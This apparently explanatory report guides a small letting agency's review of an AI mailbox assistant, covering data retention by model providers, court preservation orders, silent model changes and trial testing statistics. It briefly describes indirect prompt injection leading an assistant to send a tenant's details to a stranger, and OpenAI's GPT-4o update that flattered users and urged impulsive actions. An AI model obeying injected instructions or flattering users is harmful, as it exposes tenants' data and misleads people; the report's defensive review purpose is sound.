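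OWASP explains that fewer successful attacks reach public databases because teams work hard to stop injection. That may be true of large companies, but it can't explain much about firms with no security team. Chen and colleagues' results suggest another reason. Attackers have planted many injections on live websites, but those texts rarely work on current models unless someone revises them, and most attackers may not yet bother to do so. That could change, since *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now developing tools for indirect injection.

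Victims may also fail to notice. If the letting agency's assistant sent a tenant's phone number to a stranger, the message would sit in the sent folder among hundreds of ordinary replies, and the agency would probably find out only if the tenant complained. The low incident count is some evidence that a firm of twelve isn't under constant attack, but it is a poor guide to how many attacks have worked.

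OWASP advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model, and limiting what the model may do and where its output can go. The letting agency can do much of this in the settings by leaving automatic sending off and connecting only the records needed for the replies.

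## Can a reviewer find out where the data goes and how long it is kept?

Even if nobody attacks the letting agency's assistant, every email it handles leaves copies with several companies. The office manager can usually find out from contracts, supplier lists and published terms which companies those are and how long each says it will keep its copy. It is much harder to check whether the companies do what they say, and their commitments have more exceptions than a one-line answer on a form would suggest.

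### The copies of one email

Suppose a tenant writes that the heating has failed and that her baby has asthma. The message arrives in the agency's mailbox, and the vendor's software saves it in a database with the tenancy record and the draft reply so that staff can review the conversation. The vendor's error logs may capture the same text, an analytics company may receive some of it, and backups copy the whole database. The model provider may store the text as conversation history, log it to detect abuse, let its staff read it if a filter flags it or, if the terms allow, train a later model on it.

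| Copy | What the office manager can establish | What the manager must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's database | The period in the contract, and any deletion setting | That deletion happens on time |
| Vendor's logs and analytics | Which companies receive data, from the supplier list | Whether the logs contain the text of emails |
| Vendor's backups | How long the vendor keeps them, if it answers | That deleted emails also disappear from them |
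| Provider's conversation history | The provider's rules for each feature | Which features the vendor uses |
| Provider's abuse logs | The standard period | Whether the vendor has a special agreement |
| Text flagged for human review | The maximum period and who may read it | Whether a filter flagged anything, and who did read it |
| Training data | Whether the contract and the provider's terms rule it out | That the companies comply |

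The vendor processes tenants' data on the agency's behalf, so under Article 28 of the GDPR it needs the agency's written permission to pass the data to another company. Vendors usually get general permission through their standard contract, publish a list of suppliers, and have to announce changes so that customers can object. The office manager can read the list in five minutes. If no AI company is on it, either the vendor runs the model itself or the list is incomplete, and the manager can ask which.

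A reviewer who knows which model a product uses may still not know whose data terms apply. A vendor can buy Anthropic's Claude models directly or through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. With Bedrock, Amazon handles the data under its own terms, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

### What the model providers promise

Providers have different terms for business customers and individual users. The vendor's software sends requests to the model through an API, which is covered by the business terms. If a member of staff pastes the tenant's email into a personal chatbot account, the consumer terms apply, and no review of the vendor's product would cover that use.

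The business terms below come from OpenAI's API documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and the terms of Google Cloud. The consumer terms come from OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and, for Google, ConductAtlas, an independent service that monitors companies' terms. OpenAI's API documentation is from late 2026, since it mentions a service that closed in September 2026. The Anthropic and Google pages are undated, so a buyer should check them again.

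| Provider | Business customers | Individual users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abuse logs for up to 30 days; some features store data until the customer deletes it; no training unless the customer opts in | Removes a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it |
| Anthropic | Deletes API data within 30 days; keeps flagged text for up to 2 years | Removes a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it; keeps data for up to 5 years, without identities, if the user allows training; keeps flagged text for up to 2 years |
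| Google | Gemini API: 55 days. Google Cloud: up to 90 days for suspicious prompts | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 or 36 |

How long data is kept can depend more on which features the vendor uses than on the headline retention period. One of OpenAI's main interfaces stores replies for at least 30 days by default, and another keeps whole conversations until the vendor deletes them. A vendor could truthfully say that OpenAI deletes its abuse logs after 30 days and still have years of tenants' emails on OpenAI's servers. The office manager can't see which feature the assistant uses, but can ask whether the provider stores conversations and who deletes them.

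Flagged text is another exception. Tenants write to their agents about violence and self-harm, so a filter could flag a genuine email. Anthropic would then keep the text for up to two years and the filter's scores for up to seven. Authorised Google Cloud employees may read prompts that its filters flag. By default, Google Cloud exempts customers with a master agreement from having prompts logged for this purpose, but not those that only accepted its online terms, as a small vendor probably did.

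Outsiders can't easily check who reads the text. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that workers at other companies review conversations without users' consent. The allegation is unproven and concerns the consumer product, but nobody could confirm it or rule it out by reading a supplier list.

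### Zero-retention agreements

Some vendors advertise that their model provider keeps nothing, which usually means they have a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't store requests or replies after answering. The letting agency can't get one for its assistant because the account belongs to the vendor. OpenAI has to approve each customer and sets additional requirements. Anthropic also decides case by case, through its sales team, and enables zero retention separately for each organisation.

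These agreements have gaps. OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety filters. At both companies, the agreement excludes features that need storage, such as uploaded files. It also doesn't cover the vendor's own database. Chat & Ask AI leaked its users' conversations from the developer's copy, which zero retention at every model provider wouldn't have prevented.

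The terms can also change with the model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, this requirement overrides earlier zero-retention commitments. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, the latest designated on 9 November. A vendor with a zero-retention agreement generally had to switch retention on before using one of these models, so it would have known its terms had changed. The letting agency would have known only if the vendor told it.

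Anthropic has since offered some customers a temporary exemption, and is introducing a way for customers to hold the monitoring data themselves. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after notifying them in writing, and that notice would also go to the vendor. The office manager could ask, "Does your zero-retention agreement cover the model and every feature our assistant uses, and will you tell us if that changes?"

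### What the four forms ask about

The ICO's template covers the most topics, including storage, deletion and how the organisation will make its suppliers comply. A manager who answered its data questions for every company in the chain would fill in much of the table of copies. But the question about how long the organisation will keep the data is one of six in a single box, and the form has no prompt about logs, backups, human review or training. "Six years, then we delete it" would look like a complete answer even if it applied only to the agency's own mailbox.

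The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet includes almost nothing about what happens to the buyer's data, with no questions about retention, deletion, suppliers or the model provider's name. The closest question is whether decisions that staff overwrite feed back into the system, and the answer could reveal that the vendor learns from its customers' corrections.

The Texas Bar form has yes/no/unknown questions about training and deletion. A vendor thinking only of its own database could honestly answer yes to deletion while the model provider keeps a copy. Under Apple's rules on privacy policies and third-party AI, a reviewer should at least be able to find the developer's retention terms and the provider's name.

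A small firm could borrow better questions from existing guidance. GovRAMP's *Asking Your Providers About AI*, written for US public bodies, includes a question about whether the buyer, the vendor or the model provider protects the data at each point. The *GAI Terms of Use Checklist* from Illinois ARDC, the state's regulator of lawyers, includes a rule that neither the vendor nor the model provider may train on customers' data without written consent.

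### What privacy policies leave out

Many small buyers will look for these answers in the vendor's privacy policy. In *What's On Your Mind?*, Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined how much 25 popular Android apps for mental health and life coaching disclose in their privacy policies. They read the policies with the help of two language models, inspected the apps' code, and recorded which companies the apps contacted during use.

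Fourteen of the policies mention sending data to third-party AI, but only five name the provider. The other nine use general terms such as "AI services". The remaining 11 policies don't mention third-party AI, and three of them cover apps whose main interface is a chatbot (Talkie, Ash and Neurofit). Those three may run their own models and have nothing to disclose, but a reader can't tell from the policies. The human readers and both language models agreed on which policies named a provider, so the counts are reliable, although the sample is small and doesn't include office software.

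An app may use more providers than its developer names. The developer of Rosebud, a journaling app, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq, but the app downloaded a list of models that included Google's Gemma. This doesn't show that Google received any data, because other companies can run Gemma themselves. Rocky, a coaching app, sent the text of each coaching message to an Amazon voice service that its policy doesn't mention. Disclosure of analytics was worse. For 18 of the 20 apps that the researchers could use fully, the policy left out at least half of the trackers, which are pieces of other companies' code that report on an app's use.

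Georgiou and colleagues could see only the first company that the phone contacted. If an app sent text to its developer's server and the server passed it on, they could not see where it went next. The mailbox assistant works this way, so even a specialist recording the agency's network traffic would see the vendor's address but nothing about the model provider. Emailing the vendor to ask would be more useful.

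Asking the developer can work. The researchers sent their findings to all 25 developers on 15 November 2026. Three had replied by the 19th, and one of them, Hapday, had updated its policy to name its AI providers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But a letting agency has less influence than researchers about to publish. Georgiou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 36% of the developers who answered formal requests under California law disclosed the categories of recipients that the law covers. If a policy doesn't mention AI, the office manager should treat the question as open.

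### When a court overrides the promise

OpenAI's 30-day limit has an exception for longer retention required by law, and in 2025 that exception affected most of its customers. In May, a US magistrate judge in a copyright lawsuit brought by the New York Times and other publishers ordered the company to preserve the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt.

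So a vendor with an ordinary API account would have been giving its customers a deletion period that no longer applied. Willison expected that paying API customers might move to other providers, but a court could make a similar order against another provider. Only customers whose data OpenAI had never stored were protected.

OpenAI's obligation to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the two sides recorded in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still has to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also continues to preserve logs from accounts linked to web domains listed by the publishers. OpenAI says the remaining store is limited data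 from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team can access.

The exception for British data might not have helped a British letting agency, because the vendor's server, not the agency's office, sent the requests to OpenAI. If that server was in the US, OpenAI may have treated the requests as American.

The publishers did get other chats. In January 2026 a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversation logs, according to National Law Review (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that these came from consumer accounts, not from business or API customers. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that in July the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs. Even with lawyers and court orders, the publishers are still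 arguing with OpenAI about what it deleted. An office manager has no realistic way to check whether a vendor deleted one tenant's email.

### How far paper gets

Paper reviews probably handle retention better than any other failure. Companies decide on suppliers and retention periods in advance and write them down, so a non-expert can read and understand them before the purchase. A promise to delete emails after 30 days is also easier to prove false than a claim to be "protected against prompt injection". However, researchers don't seem to have measured how often ordinary reviewers notice a missing deletion period, so no detection rate supports this judgement.

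The office manager can't tell from any document whether the vendor has left its database open to strangers, but can limit what a leak would reveal by choosing a vendor that deletes emails sooner. If the agency receives 300 emails a week, a vendor that deletes them after 30 days holds about 1,300 at a time, and one that keeps them for two years holds about 31,000.

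## Does a review still hold after the vendor changes the model?

Some of what the office manager learned will stay true. If the vendor's software can open only one tenant's record at a time, a new model can't open more. But anything learned by watching the assistant work, such as how often its drafts contained mistakes, may stop being true the day the model changes. The manager usually won't hear about the change, and researchers' methods for detecting one from outside don't suit a firm of twelve. A home-made check with saved emails can catch a large drop in quality, but not a small one.

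### Who changes what, and who hears about it

The vendor's software selects a model by name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists what that name can cover: the model's weights (the numbers set by training), instructions, search tools, filters against misuse, settings, software and hardware. Providers update these parts on their own schedules, often without changing the name. They may also give different customers or regions different versions during tests. The vendor can make its own changes too.

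| Change | Who makes it | Who would tell the letting agency |
|---|---|---|
| New version under the same model name | Model provider | The vendor, if the provider announced it and the vendor passes it on |
| Move to another company's model | Vendor | The vendor, if a new company will receive tenants' data |
| Cheaper model for some requests | Vendor, or a company that hosts the model | Probably nobody |
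| New instructions or filters | Vendor or model provider | Probably nobody |
| Forced withdrawal | A government, through the model provider | The vendor, or the news |

Data protection law requires the vendor to announce a new supplier that will process tenants' data, but not a new model from the same supplier. A vendor that buys its models through Amazon's Bedrock could probably replace one developer's model with another's without changing its supplier list, because Amazon handles the data in both cases.

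A vendor can sensibly send simple requests, such as a short email about a dripping tap, to a cheaper model. But an office manager who tested the assistant with five difficult emails may never have seen that model, which could be answering most of the tenants.

None of these changes needs the agency's consent or any action by its staff. An automatic update gave Urban VPN's users the version that copied their chats, and a change on the vendor's server wouldn't show up as an update.

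### What a finding refers to

Security researchers tie their findings to specific versions or files. A public record of a software flaw lists the affected versions. An auditor can also record a file's hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the file changes, and use it years later to check whether a file is the one they examined.

Ristea and Mavroudis argue that findings about AI services need the same kind of stable reference. They call a name stable over a context, such as a period of time or a group of users, if it always leads to the same configuration in that context. A claim that a system is safe then has two parts: that somebody examined a configuration and found it safe, and that people now reach the same configuration under that name. They call a claim "bound" when the name is stable for as long as people rely on the claim. If the name isn't stable, the claim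 may still be true, but nobody can tell whether it describes the system they are using.

Suppose the office manager writes in March that the assistant refused to give one tenant's phone number to another. The finding refers to the assistant by its product name. The vendor runs some version of its software under that name, the software calls a model by name, and the provider runs some configuration under the model's name. Any of these can change without the others.

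The manager can't keep any of them from changing but can write down the date, the model the vendor said it was using, the settings, and which mailbox and records were connected. That takes five minutes and lets the manager ask in September, "Are you still using the model you named in March?"

How much a model change matters depends on the finding. Limits enforced by the vendor's software still apply after the change. A contractual deletion period does too, unless the new model comes from a different company or under different terms. Error rates, tone and resistance to prompt injection may change because they depend on the model.

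### OpenAI's fingerprints

Providers offer some ways to track model changes. OpenAI sells dated versions of its models, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which it describes as fixed. One of its interfaces also returned a system_fingerprint code with each reply to identify the configuration that produced it. OpenAI advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that something had changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the codes stay the same when the customer changes nothing. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names, for a total of 69,600 requests. They used a single account and kept every setting constant, so any variation came from OpenAI.

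| Model name | Different fingerprints | Share of replies with the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1, undated | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1, dated 14 April 2025 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o, undated | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o, dated 6 August 2024 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o, dated 20 November 2024 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o, dated 13 May 2024 | 37 | 18.8% |

No model name had a stable fingerprint, including the four dated versions. Even for the most stable of them, two replies picked at random would have had the same fingerprint less than 19% of the time. A vendor that recorded one fingerprint in March and a different one in May would have learned almost nothing from the difference.

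Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the fingerprint field is useless as a stable reference, and their study supports that. They didn't compare what the model wrote, so the study doesn't show that dated models drift in their behaviour. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint covers. A new one could mean new weights, or only that the request went to a different group of machines, with no difference a tenant would notice. A constant fingerprint wouldn't prove that the replies had stayed the same, either.

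The data offer slight evidence that dated names do some good. Two of the three dated gpt-4o versions shared no fingerprints with any other name. The undated gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 version, which OpenAI's documentation said the undated name pointed to at the time. OpenAI seems to keep its versions separate while constantly changing something underneath them. A vendor that requests a dated version is therefore probably better protected than one that doesn't, but it cannot prove this to a customer. OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface.

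### Catching a substitute from outside

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a customer can use obvious methods to catch a company that sells one model and quietly serves a cheaper one. It concentrates on quantized models, which are compressed copies that store the weights less precisely and cost less to run.

The office manager would probably start by asking the assistant which model it is. Cai and colleagues asked several models questions like this 500 times each. The models could usually name their family or developer, but they gave reliable answers about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction identifying the model as Meta's Llama often made it give the wrong name. A vendor's standing instructions could easily include a line like that for an innocent reason, such as giving the assistant a brand name.

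The more technical methods did little better:

- Software trained to recognise a model's writing style had told different families apart about 98% of the time in earlier research. With a model and its compressed copy, it was right about half the time, which is no better than guessing.
- Exam-style tests barely separated them. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%.
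- A statistical comparison of many replies worked for some large models when every reply came from the compressed copy. When only 20% did, it raised the alarm about as often as it would for an honest provider.

Cai and colleagues got a much stronger signal from log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. But some providers don't release them, and the customer needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison. Secure hardware that certifies which model is running would be stronger still, and it reduced the number of words a busy machine served by less than 3%. But the provider has to install it, and has little reason to do so for a vendor's small customers.

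Later methods are better. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the service once and to their own copy of the model many times, then rank the service's reply among the copy's replies. If the models are the same, the ranks are spread evenly across prompts. The test works with ordinary-looking prompts, so a dishonest provider can't easily spot it and answer with the genuine model.

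A substituted model is hard to detect because honest companies run the same model in different ways. They choose how varied the replies should be, penalise repetition or add their own instructions, and each choice changes the text. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026, at TokenRhythm Technologies) describes a test that allows for this. It scores how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts all the scores together for the service's apparent settings, and counts the replies that remain very surprising. An honest service's settings shift the scores of the whole batch, so the adjustment can account for them, but a substitute leaves a few replies that still don't fit.

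The false-alarm check covered 26 ordinary services, each running one of two downloadable models, Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. With 200 requests, the highest false-alarm rate for any service was 6.9%. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. An adapted version of Zhu and colleagues' test, which had to allow for the same normal variation among services, detected none of the 10% mixtures it was tried on.

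The detection rate depended heavily on how similar the substitute was. These are the results for Qwen3.8-27B when a substitute wrote 10% of 200 replies:

| Substitute | Short replies | Longer replies, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
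| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

Doubling the number of requests helped in most cases, but in the last one the test still detected nothing in longer replies. Neighbouring releases of the same model are the hardest to tell apart, and a product that follows its provider's releases will usually change from one such release to the next.

A letting agency couldn't use the test even if it hired someone to run it. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, which nobody outside the companies has for GPT, Claude or Gemini. The auditor also has to send prompts straight to the model. The agency's emails reach the model wrapped in the vendor's instructions and a tenancy record, and this added text would look like cheating. One service openly adds its own instructions, and Mei and colleagues' test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of those with longer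 ones.

The vendor is better placed to check. If it rents a downloadable model from a hosting company, it could test that company with less than 16 US cents in fees and a few minutes on a suitable graphics processor. The office manager could ask whether the vendor does this, but very few small vendors are likely to have heard of such tests.

### Two changes that became public

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the new version as "overly flattering or agreeable". The company's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.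 ChatGPT users therefore had three configurations in under a week, all named GPT-4o, before getting the original back.

OpenAI didn't proactively announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later said its release notes had contained too little information about the changes. Its tests of the new version generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released it. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes to the models in ChatGPT. In a fuller announcement, OpenAI could have told customers what was different, but it couldn't have warned them that the model was worse, because it didn't know.

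In its account, OpenAI discusses ChatGPT but doesn't say whether products that vendors had built on GPT-4o changed too. The letting agency would certainly have been exposed to the change if its staff were pasting tenants' emails into ChatGPT. An assistant that agrees too readily could draft a reply accepting a tenant's unfounded claim for compensation.

The second case was far more abrupt. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21pm US Eastern time on Friday 12 June (10:21pm in Britain), it received a US government order to suspend access by any foreign national, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working, so a vendor that had built on Fable 5 could either let its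 product fail or move to another model over the weekend.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique that worried the government, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding work. When it blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A vendor that resumed using Fable 5 therefore had a product with the same model name, a stricter filter and, for some requests, a different model. Anthropic published this change, but each vendor decides whether its product tells its own users when a request is blocked and rerouted.

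A mailbox assistant for letting agents is unlikely to have been running on Anthropic's most capable public model three days after its release, so few firms of this kind will have noticed its withdrawal. But something similar could happen again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the government still hadn't published its framework for AI models, so it's unclear even which models the framework covers. Vendors may not foresee another withdrawal in time to warn their customers.

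### Forty saved emails

The office manager can't tell whether the model has changed but can test whether the assistant has got worse, which matters more. The manager saves 40 typical emails, each with a note of what a correct draft must and must not contain, and runs them through the assistant with automatic sending switched off. Later the manager runs the same 40 again and checks whether more drafts are wrong. Comparing the wording wouldn't help, because a language model usually phrases things differently each time.

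The question is how many errors should cause concern. Suppose the assistant normally gets 5% of drafts wrong. The manager would expect two errors in 40 but would often see one or three by luck. If each draft has the same chance p of being wrong, and one error doesn't make another more likely, then

chance of exactly k errors in 40 = C(40, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 40 drafts are wrong. With p = 0.05, the chance of no errors is 12.85%. The chances of one, two, three and four errors are 27.06%, 27.77%, 18.51% and 9.01%. Together these come to 95.2%, so five or more errors will occur only 4.8% of the time if nothing has changed. That makes five a reasonable alarm level.

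The same sum with other values of p gives the chance that the alarm sounds after the assistant has got worse:

| True share of drafts that are wrong | Chance of five or more errors in 40 |
|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 4.8% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 15% | 74% |
| 20% | 92% |

The manager will probably notice if the error rate triples to 15%, but probably not if it doubles. An alarm at four errors would catch 87% of rises to 15% but raise the false alarm rate to 14%. An alarm at six would cut false alarms to 1.4% but catch only 57% of those rises. Checking more emails improves both figures. With 100 emails and an alarm at ten errors, false alarms fall to about 3% and the check catches about 94% of rises to 15%. At two minutes a draft, 40 emails take 80 minutes and 100 take more than three hours, so 40 is probably as many as a small firm will keep checking.

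Some emails are harder than others, which breaks the assumption that every draft has the same chance of being wrong. For the same average error rates, this makes false alarms slightly rarer and a rise to 15% slightly easier to catch. Errors that come in groups are a bigger problem. If a new model makes mistakes only about deposits, the result depends almost entirely on how many of the 40 emails mention deposits.

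The starting error rate is also uncertain, because two errors in the first run are consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. If the true rate were 10%, the check would raise an alarm in 37% of later runs even if nothing had changed. Running the 40 emails two or three times at the beginning gives a better idea of the normal error rate. A manager who repeats the check every month for a year has about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm, even when the true rate stays at 5%. The first response to an alarm should therefore be easy steps, namely running the emails again and asking the vendor what has changed.

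Some faults justify stopping before a fifth error, such as a single draft that gives a tenant's phone number to someone else. But the check is likely to miss rare faults. If a new model makes this mistake once in 200 emails, a check of 40 emails has only an 18% chance of catching it. Ordinary emails also can't show whether the new model is more vulnerable to prompt injection than the old one, because none of them contains an attack.

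A monthly check would most likely have missed the flattering version of GPT-4o, because it was in use for about four days. It would be better to run the emails after every vendor announcement as well as on a fixed date.

### What the forms ask, and what a contract can add

Of the four forms, only the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet has a direct question about model changes. A vendor may answer it only for its own software and leave out the foundation model that the software is built on. An answer like "We update our models regularly to improve performance" would complete the field but give the office manager nothing to act on.

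A tool that scores 15 on the Texas Bar form in March keeps that score indefinitely. Article 35 of the GDPR requires the letting agency to review its DPIA at least when the risk changes, but the agency may learn late that the vendor has changed the model. Apple's ban on undisclosed new features wouldn't cover a replacement model that does the same job less well.

The office manager could add three questions to any of these forms: "Which model does the assistant use now? Do you request a dated version of it? Will you email us before you change it?" The answers are more useful in the contract than on the form, along with terms for what happens if the model changes.

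A notice clause should cover a new model, a new model provider, and any new ability to send messages, change records or reach other services. For emergencies, such as the withdrawal of Fable 5, it should instead require notice within a couple of working days. The vendor can only pass on what it knows, and a provider's release notes may contain too little detail, as OpenAI's did for the GPT-4o update. The clause is also hard to enforce, because the letting agency can't detect most model changes. It is still worth having because an honest vendor will put the agency on its mailing list.

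A pinning clause commits the vendor to a dated version of the model for a set period. It prevents the most common surprise, in which the provider points an undated model name at a new release. It doesn't stop the provider from changing filters or software behind the dated name, and the vendor can't keep using the version once the provider retires it. Most small vendors run one product for all their customers and won't keep an old model going for one letting agency. Pinning can also do harm, because a vendor that stays on an old model misses improvements in resistance to prompt injection.

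An exit clause lets the agency leave without penalty if a change makes the product worse or moves tenants' data to a company the agency doesn't accept. It should include a refund of any prepaid fees, a usable copy of the agency's data and a date for deleting the rest, though the agency has to trust the vendor to delete it. The agency also has to be able to answer its emails as soon as it leaves, which is harder if staff have stopped writing replies themselves.

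A vendor may refuse to give a customer this small any of the three clauses. The office manager can still get much of the benefit of an exit clause by paying monthly instead of yearly, which usually costs a little more but needs no negotiation.

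## What can a non-expert learn by trying the product?

An afternoon of trials can show the office manager things that no document contains: how often the assistant gets an answer wrong, whether it invents facts, how it handles tenants who write in unusual ways, and whether it does things nobody asked for. The manager can judge all this well without training in AI, because they know, for example, what the agency tells tenants about deposits. But a trial this short catches only faults that happen fairly often, and ordinary emails won't reveal faults that appear only when someone attacks the assistant.

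### Choosing what to try

*Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a set of voluntary guidelines from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency. It covers five risks: wrong or invented answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and attacks through prompts. It describes two ways to test for them. Output testing, the only kind a deployer can do, treats the product as a black box and checks its outputs. Component testing examines the parts inside, such as filters and the system prompt.

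IMDA wrote the kit mainly for developers, testers and compliance staff, but an office manager could use its method for choosing risks. The manager would list what the agency will use the assistant for, ask which of the five risks apply to each use, and focus on the risks that could do real damage. If the assistant drafts replies to tenants, the main risks are wrong answers and one tenant's details reaching another.

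The kit's worked example, a medical chatbot, could mislead a letting agency, though. IMDA suggests that data leakage and attacks through prompts could matter less for the chatbot because it is only used internally. Only staff use the agency's assistant too, so a manager who copied this reasoning would drop both risks, even though the assistant reads emails from strangers. IMDA does recommend a few simple tests even for risks that seem minor.

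The kit's ready-made tests won't help much either, because they cover subjects such as Singapore's law and hateful content. The agency needs its own.

### Thirty emails with the answers noted first

The manager can write 30 test cases from the agency's past emails. Because nobody has approved the vendor yet, the manager should change names, addresses and anything else that identifies a tenant, and set up a test mailbox with invented tenancy records. Here is one way to divide the cases:

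| Kind of email | Number | Example | Note written beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine question | 12 | When is my rent due? | The date in the record, and no other |
| Question the records can't answer | 6 | Can I keep a dog? (The tenancy agreement doesn't mention pets.) | Staff will check; no invented rule |
| Unusual writer | 6 | A long message in poor English, with a smell of gas mentioned near the end | Deals with the gas first |
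| Request to refuse | 4 | A neighbour wants the landlord's mobile number | No number; passes the email to staff |
| Nothing to do | 2 | Thanks, all sorted | No change to any record |

The manager should write the notes before seeing any drafts because people are easily impressed by fluent text. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to treat long, dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible, and they missed factual errors. If the manager has already written down "the 1st of the month", they only have to check whether the draft gives that date.

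Careful people also skip checks they haven't planned. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering Systems* (2026) reports that every specialist in the study compared the system's answers with the relevant research papers, but only one in ten set out to check its citations. If a draft quotes a clause of the tenancy agreement, the manager should look it up.

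A manager testing the product with tenants' emails should keep the tenants' own wording. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, researchers gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people and to three language models. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using any source they liked. Tests with simulated patients didn't predict these failures. The models are now old, but a manager who types in complete, accurate questions could miss similar failures, since real tenants leave out the flat number and describe the wrong tap.

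To find actions nobody asked for, the manager should look beyond the drafts after the trial and check the sent folder, the calendar and the invented records for changes. The manager can safely switch on automatic sending if every address in the test mailbox belongs to the agency.

IMDA also recommends repeating tests, since answers vary between runs. It recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. A mailbox that takes in repairs, rent, deposits and complaints is arguably a wider topic, so 30 prompts is about the fewest worth running. The manager can keep these cases and add ten more when checking the product after a model change.

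### What no failures in 30 means

Suppose all 30 drafts are right. If the assistant gets a share p of drafts wrong, and one error doesn't make another more likely, the chance of a clean trial is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean trial is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

So the manager can say with 95% confidence that the assistant gets at most about 9.5% of such drafts wrong. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n trials without a failure, which here is 10%. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

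A limit of 9.5% is not very reassuring for an agency that gets 300 emails a week, since up to 28 drafts a week could be wrong. The next table shows how often the trial would miss faults of different frequencies.

| True share of drafts that are wrong | Chance that 30 trials show no failure | Wrong drafts at 300 emails a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 30 a week |
| 5% | 21% | 15 a week |
| 1% | 74% | 3 a week |
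| 0.1% | 97% | About one every three weeks |

If one draft in a thousand contained another tenant's address, the agency would get about 15 such drafts a year. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, the manager would need to check about 3,000 drafts and find no such error. At two minutes a draft, that would take 100 hours.

Even IMDA's kit understates how much testing it takes to detect rare failures. It gives roughly 10,000 prompts as enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 prompts would produce at least one failure only about 63% of the time (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), and 99.99% confidence requires about 92,000 prompts.

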